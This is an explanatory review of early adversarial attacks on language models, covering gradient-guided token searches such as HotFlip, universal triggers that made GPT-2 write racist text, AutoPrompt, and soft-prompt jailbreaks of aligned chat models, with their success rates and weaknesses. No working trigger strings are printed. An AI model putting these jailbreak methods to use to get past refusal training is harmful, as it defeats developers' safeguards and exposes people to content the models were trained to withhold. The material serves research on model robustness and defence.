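# Early attacks on aligned language models, from hand-written jailbreaks to universal suffixes

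## Aligned chatbots and adversarial examples

An aligned language model is a text-generating system that its developer has trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model give harmful output it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are plain prose written by hand. Others are near-gibberish strings found by computer search, and a few of these work on many different requests, even on models not used in the search. Researchers developed the main methods between 2019 and July 2023, on models that newer ones have since surpassed. They took many of their ideas from earlier work on programs that label images.

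### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) illustrate the choice of unit with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives 36 units, which is wasteful. Splitting it into words gives only 7, but requires a very large vocabulary and leaves the model unable to handle words absent from its training data. Developers therefore use fragments such as "ing" and "pre", keep common words whole, and include single characters as a fallback. A common way to find the fragments is byte pair encoding, a compression algorithm that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to splitting words. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair.

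Every token has a number $v$ in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for it, the token's embedding. In symbols, the embedding is $W_e[:,v]$, column $v$ of a large matrix $W_e$ whose entries the model learned in training. The model adds a second vector for the token's position, then passes everything through a stack of layers that mix in information from the earlier tokens. At the last position this leaves a vector $h$. Another matrix, $W_u$, converts $h$ into one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

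$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}, \qquad z = W_u h$$

The application picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output $y_1,\dots,y_n$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each given what came before, the whole reply has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Many automated attacks on language models change the input $x$ to raise this product for an output the attacker wants.

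The usual tool for that is the gradient. During training, a program computes a loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real text) and then calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, would change the loss. Training repeats this many times, each time moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same calculation to find how the loss would change if the input changed instead of the weights.

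### Training a model to refuse

A model trained only to predict web text makes a poor assistant. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) give two reasons: the internet contains few instructions paired with answers, and a faithful model of the internet also reproduces its toxicity and profanity.

Instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to follow instructions. The developer collects instructions paired with good responses and continues training the model on them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of the behaviour it wanted. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from the contractors and from customers.

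The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The team then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, and the last stage used 31,000. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The gain in harmlessness was smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on prompts that asked the model to be respectful. Neither figure measures how the model behaves on inputs designed to defeat its training.

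Later chatbots also learned to refuse requests by stating that they cannot help. The model generates a refusal token by token, from the same distributions as all its other output. Training makes the refusal likely and the harmful answer unlikely, but a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the harmful answer remains possible. Developers can also put separate filters around the model. In a September 2026 survey of jailbreak research, Mia, Wu and colleagues report that modern models often resist plainly harmful requests better than earlier ones did, but that carefully constructed prompts still get past them.

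A chatbot's user also writes only part of what the model receives. The application wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed frame of text and special tokens. A simplified version of the one in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), with a harmless request in it, looks like this:

| Part of the input, in order | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Standing instruction to be helpful and avoid harm | The application |
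| Marker that opens the user's turn | The application |
| **The message: "Suggest a name for a bakery."** | **The user** |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | The application |

The model's reply begins after the last row. Carlini and colleagues stress that the user can type anything into the message but cannot change the markers or the earlier conversation.

### Adversarial examples in images

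An adversarial example is an input that someone builds to make a model behave in a way its developer did not want. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who worked with image classifiers, networks that take in a picture and put out a label. They took an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ give that label:

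$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

They could not solve this exactly, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the classifier's loss on the label $l$. This method worked on every network they tried. They made changes that were hard to see to a series of photographs, and the classifier AlexNet then labelled all of them "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when the noise was so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but a chosen perturbation less than a tenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

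*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes neural networks' sensitivity to small input changes to their largely linear behaviour. A linear function adds up contributions from all its inputs, so thousands of tiny changes that push the output in the same direction can together change it a lot. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines the same weakness in convolutional networks, the type most associated with images.

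Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples built for one network can fool another, though much less often, an effect now called transfer. They split a set of digits in two and trained a network of the same design on each half. Examples built for one network caused it to err every time but caused errors on only 5.9% of digits in the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the perturbations by a little over half, the other network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the new strength still caused errors on under 3% of digits.

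All of these perturbations belong to one image each. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked for a single perturbation $v$ that works on nearly any image. Writing $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to $x$, they required

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_x\big[\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\xi$ caps the size of the perturbation and $\delta$ is the share of images that may escape. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ fails on an image, it finds the smallest extra push that changes the label, adds this to $v$, and shrinks the result if it has grown past the cap. With 10,000 images to work from, the perturbations changed the label of between 78% and 94% of 50,000 fresh images, depending on which of six networks was the target. They transferred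 too. The one built on a network called VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the other five.

This attack has an easier goal than the ostrich experiment, since any change of label counts and the attacker does not choose the new one. In return, the attacker can compute the result once and reuse it.

### Why text is harder

Slightly changing a pixel's brightness leaves an image almost the same, but adding one to a token's number in the vocabulary gives an unrelated token. The method of nudging every input value along the gradient therefore can't be applied to tokens directly. An attacker can nudge the embeddings, which are ordinary vectors, but the resulting vectors will usually match no token in the vocabulary, and a chat window accepts only text. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 free positions allow about $10^{94}$ different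 strings.

The gradient can still serve as a hint. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, though the work dates from 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already considered inputs that can change only in discrete steps. They suggested moving from the current input to the allowed neighbour whose change best aligns with the gradient. Later searches over tokens recognizably descend from this idea, though it took years to make them work well on large models.

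Early attacks on text also had to fool the model without changing the right answer for a human reader. An altered photograph of a panda still obviously shows a panda, but changing one word of a sentence can change its meaning, and then the model is not wrong to give a different answer.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this problem by adding to the original text without changing it. They tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. A program altered the names and key words in a question, made up an answer and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any statement that contradicted the true answer. One question was which quarterback had played in a certain Super Bowl at 38. When the researchers added a sentence about another man and a fictitious "Champ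 Bowl", the system named the wrong player. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the true one, fell from 75% to 36%. The human score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% when the researchers added one such sentence, chosen at random.

A second version of the attack did not require grammatical text. It appended ten English words, tried replacements at each position, and kept whichever word lowered the system's expected score the most. The average F1 score across four systems fell to about 7%. Jia and Liang did nothing to ensure that the added words left the true answer intact, but the strings were gibberish and so were unlikely to contradict it.

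Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, changed the text itself, one synonym at a time. Their program looked up words with a similar meaning, used a language model to discard those that did not fit the sentence, and chose the replacement that most raised the probability of the wrong label. It kept a population of altered texts, combined the best of them and repeated the process. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific", along with a few similar swaps, made a sentiment classifier label a damning film review as positive. The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews with at most a fifth of the words changed. On a task that required judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences were much shorter, it succeeded on 70% with at most a quarter of the words changed.

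When 20 volunteers labelled the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how different the original and altered versions were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call the average rating of 2.23 a small difference, but it is not far below the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

Someone attacking a chatbot can ignore most of these constraints. The attacker is often the user, so there is no third person to deceive, and nonsense in the message doesn't matter as long as the model still answers the request. But the goal is harder to achieve. An attack on a sentiment classifier with two labels only has to switch the label, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model write a passage it has learned to avoid.

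### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

Comparing attacks requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and what counts as success. Biggio and colleagues defined theirs in nearly these terms before attacking a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so their attacker could only add keywords, up to a limit, and succeeded if the detector classified the file as harmless. Against a simple linear detector, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough.

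Biggio and colleagues ran the experiment at two levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has only inputs and outputs. Their less informed attacker knew the type of detector and the features it used, but not its weights, and trained a substitute on 100 files that the real detector had labelled. Attacks built on the substitute transferred to the real detector with only slightly less success. Usage of "black-box" varies somewhat. Alzantot and colleagues applied the term to an attacker who also receives the model's confidence scores, which many public chatbots do not reveal.

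A failed attack may only mean that the search was weak, as the PDF study showed. Neural networks at first looked much more robust than the linear detector, because their gradients were close to zero over large regions and the search stalled before it found anything. Adding a term that drew the search towards the features of legitimate files allowed it to make progress again.

Studies usually summarise such experiments by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own test of success. Rates based on different tests can't be meaningfully ranked. For their 97%, Alzantot and colleagues counted reviews pushed to the opposite label within a cap on changed words, while the 78% to 94% for universal perturbations includes any change of label. Mia and colleagues point out that a low success rate against a defended chatbot is also misleading on its own, because the model might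 have refused most of those requests without the defence.

Research on adversarial examples was largely separate from work on training harmless chatbots until 2023, when Carlini and colleagues connected the two by asking whether aligned models stay aligned under the worst input an adversary can construct. Attacks on language models began earlier. The first universal attack dates from 2019 and targeted GPT-2, which had not been trained to refuse requests.

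## Universal trigger phrases for GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, continues whatever text it receives. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found a nearly nonsensical sequence of six tokens that made GPT-2 write racist text when placed at the start of its input. They used a gradient-guided search, which they also applied to classifiers and question-answering systems. To estimate quickly which token to swap for which, they adapted a method called HotFlip.

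### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about a South African township's 100th birthday moved the label from world news to science and technology. An attacker can find such a change by running the classifier on every possible one-character substitution, but for a 200-character story and a 70-symbol alphabet, this takes 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs. HotFlip estimates the effects of all these substitutions from one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

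The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion. Hold every token fixed except one, and treat the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as a function of the embedding $e$ at that position. For a replacement token with embedding $e'$,

$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}(e)$ is the same for every replacement, so only the last term matters for ranking them:

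$$\text{score}(e') = (e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

A negative score predicts that the swap will lower the loss. Wallace and colleagues looked for the lowest score because they wanted to lower the loss on an output they had chosen. Ebrahimi and colleagues had looked for the highest, to raise the loss on the correct label.

In an invented example with embeddings of only two numbers, the current token has embedding $(1, 0)$ and the gradient there is $(0.5, -1)$. Three tokens could replace it:

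| Candidate | Embedding $e'$ | Difference $e'-e$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 − 1 = −1.0 |
| C | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 + 0 = +0.5 |

Candidate A has the lowest predicted loss, but a Taylor expansion is only reliable close to its starting point, and another token's embedding may be far away. If the current loss is 3.0, the scores might predict a loss of 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B. The true losses could easily be 2.6 and 2.1, which would make B the better choice. It is therefore safer to use the scores to pick a shortlist and then run the model on each candidate in it. Wallace and colleagues did this, and later token searches kept both stages, differing mainly in which positions they test at each step.

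HotFlip worked very well when it changed characters. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters in a story, the classifier gave a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. Replacing whole words was much harder. To preserve the meaning, the researchers required each replacement to have a similar sense and the same part of speech. They could then make only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Wallace and colleagues avoided this restriction by adding words in front of a text without changing the text itself, much as Jia and Liang had done with their extra sentences.

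### One trigger for many inputs

A HotFlip example belongs to one text. Wallace and colleagues wanted a single string $t_{adv}$, which they called a universal adversarial trigger, that would work on any input $t$. This carries over to text the goal that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had set for images. They wrote it as an expected loss:

$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv}; t))\big]$$

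Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\tilde{y}$ is the output that the attacker wants, and $f(t_{adv}; t)$ is the model's output when the trigger precedes the input. A trigger can reach a low average loss by doing extremely well on some texts and failing on others, so minimizing the average doesn't guarantee success on each input. "Universal" therefore means that the trigger is intended to work on any input, and the success rate measures how often it does.

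A universal trigger is also more useful to an attacker. The search needs the model's weights, but once it is over anyone can paste the trigger into an input without access to the model's internals. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a placeholder, such as "the the the" for a sentiment classifier or six copies of "a" for GPT-2.
2. Put the trigger in front of every text in a batch, run the model, and compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger position, averaged over the batch.
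3. At each position, score every token in the vocabulary with the linear formula and keep the $k$ tokens with the lowest scores.
4. Starting from the left, try the $k$ candidates at the first position and measure the actual loss on the batch. Keep the best few versions of the trigger, extend each with the candidates for the next position, and carry on to the end. This is a beam search, and the number of versions it keeps is the beam size.
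5. Repeat from step 2 with a new batch until the trigger settles.

For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues used $k = 100$ and a beam size of 1, so one sweep across the six positions tested about 600 of roughly $10^{28}$ possible triggers. They chose these small values because they had few graphics processors, and they suspected that larger values would give better results. On the sentiment classifier, testing more candidates helped a lot, but a larger beam made little difference. For question answering, a larger beam improved the triggers considerably. Runs from different random starts ended at similar losses, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

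They also tried taking a small step along the gradient in embedding space and then moving to the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly.

Replacing one token in a GPT-2 trigger can change where byte pair encoding splits the text, so the tokens chosen by the search may become a different sequence once someone types them as text. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted the trigger to text after each replacement and split it into tokens again. This rarely affected the search with triggers of three to six tokens.

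### Results on classifiers and question answering

The largest effect came from a single word. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and a model has to label each pair "entailment" if the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), "contradiction" if it contradicts it, and "neutral" if it does neither. Wallace and colleagues searched for one word to put in front of every hypothesis, using the averaged gradients of two models. They kept a third model, with a different kind of embedding, out of the search.

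"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" reports that accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.94%, the mean of the three models, to 0.55%. With "nobody" added in front, the models' accuracy on these pairs was 0.03%, 0.15% and 0.50%. Some of the changed answers may have been correct, because "nobody" can turn a true statement into a false one. But "championship", which negates nothing, also left all three models below 1%.

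The third model, which the search had never used, lost the most accuracy on entailment pairs, about 90 percentage points on average over the five best words. The best words had much less effect on pairs labeled "contradiction", lowering the three models' accuracy by between 8 and 19 points.

Adding three unrelated words reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word reduced it to 46%, and ten reduced it to 13%. The team excluded words that carry sentiment so that the search couldn't just add praise or abuse. None of these classifiers was a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and today's chatbots. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues later ran the search on DistilBERT, a small transformer, in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023). Five tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%.

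The question-answering test used systems that answered questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and searched for words to put around it. They counted a success only if the system returned exactly that answer. The triggers worked on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 32% of "why" questions. Without the surrounding words, the false answer worked on only 17% of "where" questions and under 1% of "why" questions.

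These triggers transferred unevenly to three other systems. The "who" trigger's success rate, for example, fell from 48.3% to 4.2% on one of them. Building the trigger on two copies of the original system improved transfer for most question types. So did deleting some of its words by trial and error, although this required queries to the new system. A shortened "why" trigger succeeded on 72.9% of questions on the new system, more than twice its rate on the system used in the search. The full triggers were evidently fitted in part to quirks of one model.

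### Results on GPT-2

A language model tends to continue the user's text grammatically, so no trigger can force one exact sentence after every possible input. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for text similar in content to a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of racist statements, and gave the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{Y},\, t \sim \mathcal{T}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid t_{adv}, t, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\big)$$

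Each term falls as the model gives a higher probability to the next token of a target statement. The team first used racist tweets for $\mathcal{Y}$ and other tweets for the user's text $t$. They then found that about thirty manually written statements, averaging about ten tokens, gave similar results even when the search left out the user's text. The objective then no longer averages over inputs, so the trigger isn't optimized to work in front of a user's text, though it may still work there.

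Wallace and colleagues ran the search on the smallest GPT-2, which they describe as having 117 million parameters. OpenAI later said that its original counts were wrong, and Microsoft's model catalogue lists this version at 124 million. The search produced a nonsensical six-token string. The team fed it to the model 100 times and labelled each output by hand. They counted 98 outputs as offensive or about race, including 63 that were explicitly racist.

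They gave the same string to the next larger model, which they list at 345 million parameters, and 58% of 100 outputs were explicitly racist. Chance alone could explain the five-point difference in samples of this size, so the trigger transferred with no clear loss. The larger model's outputs were also more fluent. But the two models are closely related, with the same developer, the same kind of training data and the same tokens. Subhash and colleagues report that the string also worked unchanged on OPT-350M, a similar-sized model from another developer, but they give no success rate. They saw triggers transfer among several models that split text the same way.

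One part of the trigger was an ordinary word, the name of a racial group, which might have caused the racist output by itself. To check, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-2 only that word, and 2 of 100 outputs were explicitly racist. When they kept the rest of the trigger but substituted another group's name, GPT-2 still produced offensive text. Subhash and colleagues later made the same substitution and found that the racist text was then about the new group.

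The count has some weaknesses. The team acknowledge that judging a statement racist or offensive is highly subjective, and they describe no check by independent raters. Their four categories for the small model should not overlap, yet the shares add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong. More importantly, all 200 outputs came from the trigger alone, with no user text after it. The team give a few examples of the attack on user inputs but don't measure how often it succeeds. There is therefore less evidence that the triggers are universal for GPT-2 than for the classifiers, where the team tested each trigger on thousands of sentences.

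Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, repeated the search on the small GPT-2 with four other topics. For each topic they wrote three sets of target statements: one in favour, one against and one mixed. For each set they built 50 triggers and sampled 20 texts per trigger. The table gives the share of texts that were on topic, with the range across the three sets.

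| Topic | Average of 50 triggers | Best trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | 83–88% | 100% |
| Climate change | 73–86% | 100% |
| The PizzaGate conspiracy theory | 17–50% | 50–95% |
| Flat Earth | 6–19% | 55–75% |

A single reported trigger can therefore overstate how well the attack usually works, particularly on a narrow topic, where the best of 50 triggers did several times better than the average. The triggers also controlled the topic of a text much better than its stance. Texts about climate change tended to accept that humans cause it, and texts about vaccines tended to oppose them, whichever side the target statements took. On the two fringe topics, the target statements influenced the stance more, but so few texts were on topic that Heidenreich and Williams draw no general conclusion.

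### Why the triggers work

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues give a convincing explanation. People wrote the hypotheses to order, and some words turn up far more often with one label than with the others. Researchers call such accidental patterns dataset artifacts. Wallace and colleagues measured them with pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

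The value is zero if the word and the label are independent and rises as they occur together more often. Of all the words in the dataset, "nobody" had the highest value for contradiction, and most of the other trigger words also ranked near the top for the label they produced. The team then skipped the gradient search and put high-ranking words for contradiction in front of entailment pairs. Adding "no" cut one model's accuracy to 2.26%, and adding "tv" cut it to 1.45%. An attacker with only the training data could have found these triggers by counting words.

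The same reasoning may explain why triggers were less effective on contradiction pairs. Models tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair.

Word counts explain less about question answering. The word "because" has the highest association with answers to "why" questions, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But when Wallace and colleagues built triggers from words with high associations, the best of twenty attempts did only slightly better than the false answer alone. Answer-type matching is a better explanation. The systems relied on finding a phrase of the right type, such as a place for a "where" question, and made too little use of the rest of the question. Wallace and colleagues tested this by cutting each question down to its question word. The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and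 "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. The triggers also still worked when the false answer was replaced with another of the same type, such as "los angeles" for "new york".

Neither explanation applies to GPT-2, which doesn't assign labels or pick answers out of a paragraph. The nearest equivalent of an SNLI artifact would be a word that often occurs in racist text and is enough by itself to make the model produce such text, but the 2% result is evidence against that. Wallace and colleagues say only that the GPT-2 triggers, unlike some of the others, are nonsensical. Two years later, Heidenreich and Williams still called the existence of universal triggers an open question.

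Subhash and colleagues fed the four words of the GPT-2 trigger to a model in all 24 possible orders. Only 6 orders gave coherent racist text, and in 5 of those the group name came last, as in the original. When they replaced the group name with each of 100 random English words, just 5 produced problematic output. Together with the single-word test, this suggests that the effect depends on having both the nonsense and the group name, in roughly the right order.

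Subhash and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 treats the nonsense trigger much like a meaningful racist passage and continues accordingly. They averaged the vectors that the model's last layer computes for the trigger, did the same for several groups of sentences, and compressed these averages to fewer dimensions. The trigger then lay close to the racist target statements and far from neutral ones. But the last layer's vectors determine which tokens come next, and the search had selected the trigger because it made racist tokens likely. Some closeness would be expected whatever the mechanism, so the finding may describe the trigger's success more than it explains it. Subhash and colleagues also warn that compressing the vectors could give an incomplete picture. For newer, aligned models, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) instead links the most universal suffixes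 to an unusually strong influence on the last few tokens before the model's reply.

### From GPT-2 to chatbots

GPT-2 had no refusal training for a trigger to overcome. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word of web pages, without human labels. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, notes that the data include a lot of unfiltered internet content, and the model had learned to imitate racist text along with the rest. The 63% therefore shows that a short string can steer a model towards one kind of text it has already learned to produce, which is easier than making it produce text that its developer has trained it not to produce.

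Later evidence suggests that this difference matters. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the suffix attack of July 2023, which adapted the procedure of Wallace and colleagues, on 13 open chat models. Strings built on one model did not work consistently on others. Models trained on human preferences, through RLHF or a related method, were extremely hard to attack even when the search ran on them directly. Models fine-tuned only on examples of good responses were much easier to attack, although they too refused many harmful requests in ordinary use.

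The position of the trigger also limits how far the GPT-2 result applies to chatbots. Wallace and colleagues placed the trigger at the very start of the input. A chatbot's input starts with the opening part of the chat template, so a user can put a trigger no earlier than the start of a message. Moving a trigger can weaken it. In their question-answering tests, shifting the triggers from the front of the paragraph to the end lowered the success rate for "who" questions from 34.4% to 13.5%, although it raised the rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to 37.4%.

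The standard of success was also looser than for a jailbreak. Any racist output counted, even if it was unrelated to what the user had written. A jailbreak string has to change the model's behaviour while still getting it to answer a particular harmful request.

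## Automatic prompt search and prompt tuning, 2020 to 2023

The search that found a racist trigger for GPT-2 can also find a useful prompt, because both tasks require an input that makes a chosen output more likely. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups developed such searches, mostly to get correct answers from language models without retraining them. Some searches swap whole tokens, as Wallace and colleagues had done, while others adjust vectors and convert them to tokens during the search or at its end. An attacker can use any of these searches by replacing the correct answer with a harmful one.

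### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, wanted to measure what a language model already knows before anyone trains it for a particular task. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which are masked language models: they learn to fill in blanks in a text. To have such a model judge a film review, the team added a few extra tokens and a blank after the review. A set of words $\mathcal{V}_y$ represented each label $y$ ("marvelous" was one of the words for a positive review), and the probability of a label was the total probability of its words in the blank:

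$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x)$$

The search looks for extra tokens, the same for every review, that make the correct labels as likely as possible. Each step changes one position:

1. On a batch of labelled reviews, compute the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ with respect to the embedding at that position.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary with HotFlip's linear estimate and keep the $k$ best, where $k$ was 10 or 100 for the film reviews.
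3. Put each of these candidates into the prompt, run the model on a second batch, and keep the token with the lowest true loss.

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the linear scores favoured candidate A over candidate B. Suppose that on the second batch the true changes in loss are +0.2 for A and −0.6 for B. A search that used only the scores would choose A and make the prompt worse, while AutoPrompt chooses B. Testing on a second batch also helps to reject tokens that work only on the reviews used to compute the gradient. This requires $k$ extra runs of the model at every step, and trying different settings on the film reviews took two days on eight graphics processors.

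With the best prompt, RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with the team's handwritten prompt ("this movie was", followed by the blank). BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. The extra tokens may not account for all of this gain, because the program also chose the words that counted for each label, while the handwritten prompt used only "terrible" and "fantastic". In a test of factual knowledge, the model's top answer was correct 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt.

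The best prompt for RoBERTa had the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. This kind of search tends to produce gibberish whenever the loss doesn't reward readable text, even when the prompt isn't meant as an attack. Shin and colleagues note that the method extends easily to models such as GPT-2 if the blank comes at the end, which is also where a chatbot's reply begins.

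### Soft prompts

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens. They put a matrix $P$ of $p$ freely adjustable vectors in front of the embeddings of the input $X$ and trained only $P$, leaving the model's weights $\theta$ fixed:

$$\max_{P} \; \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

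Here $Y$ is the correct answer. The entries of $P$ can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works without a shortlist or swapping.

The team tested this soft prompt on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, with Google's T5 models. For small models, training a soft prompt did worse than retraining all the weights, but the gap closed as the models grew. For the largest model, with 11 billion weights, the two methods did equally well, although the soft prompt had over 20,000 times fewer numbers to train. Most models needed a prompt of more than one vector to do well, but the largest gave strong results with one.

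A single vector in a soft prompt can contain 4,096 numbers, each of which can take any value, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys less than 16 bits of information. A soft prompt therefore gives its designer, or an attacker, far more control over the model than a text of the same length.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used soft prompts to attack four open models that developers had aligned. They placed the vectors $e$ after a harmful request $x$ and lowered the loss on a reply $y$ that begins by agreeing to help:

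$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(F(x \,\|\, e^{t}),\, y)\big)$$

Each step moves every number in $e$ by the same amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction should lower the loss. Nothing limits how far the vectors can move in total.

When the team optimized a separate soft prompt for each request, every model complied with every request at some step of the optimization, except Vicuna with a single vector, which complied with 99.4%. Counting success at any step is generous. In one configuration it gave a success rate of 100%, compared with 68.5% when the team counted only the first step at which the model produced the agreeing opening. The team also counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, even though such a reply could be nonsense. But counting any step suits an attacker who runs the model at home and can read all the replies and keep the best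 one. A separate classifier rated most models' replies as significantly more toxic under attack. Universal soft prompts, optimized on half of the requests, worked on nearly all of the other half at some step.

Soft prompts can't be entered through a chat window, which accepts only text, because the optimized vectors usually match no token. An attacker also can't build a soft prompt on an open model and use it on a different model, because their embeddings differ in length and in what each direction represents.

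Soft prompts are therefore a realistic threat mainly for models with public weights. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, an attack of this type published in 2026, still assumes access to the weights. An attacker with that access could also retrain the model to stop refusing, but Schwinn and colleagues report that soft prompts required less computation and succeeded at least as often. Soft prompts are also useful for checking whether a model has lost information that its developer tried to remove. In the team's test on a version of Llama 2 retrained to forget Harry Potter, soft prompts recovered much more of the missing knowledge than direct questions did.

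### The rounding problem

To attack a chatbot with a soft prompt, an attacker would have to convert it into text. The obvious way is to replace each vector with the nearest token embedding. Suppose the optimized vector is $(0.85, 0.75)$ and the vocabulary is the three candidates from the earlier example, A at $(0,1)$, B at $(1,1)$ and C at $(2,0)$. The nearest token is B, but the loss was measured only at $(0.85, 0.75)$ during the search, and the loss at B may be very different. In a real model, embeddings have thousands of dimensions and the nearest token can be far away. An attack with 20 positions introduces such an error at each position, and the model processes all the changed vectors together.

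*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes an extreme version of this problem. For any text, it proposes, there is a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell out that text and which performs a given task almost as well as the best soft prompt. If so, the nearest tokens reveal almost nothing about what a soft prompt does. Lester and colleagues had made a compatible observation. When they started the vectors at the embeddings of words for the possible answers, those words usually remained the nearest ones after training, even though in smaller models the trained vectors worked much better than vectors started at random. They could not otherwise interpret the prompts.

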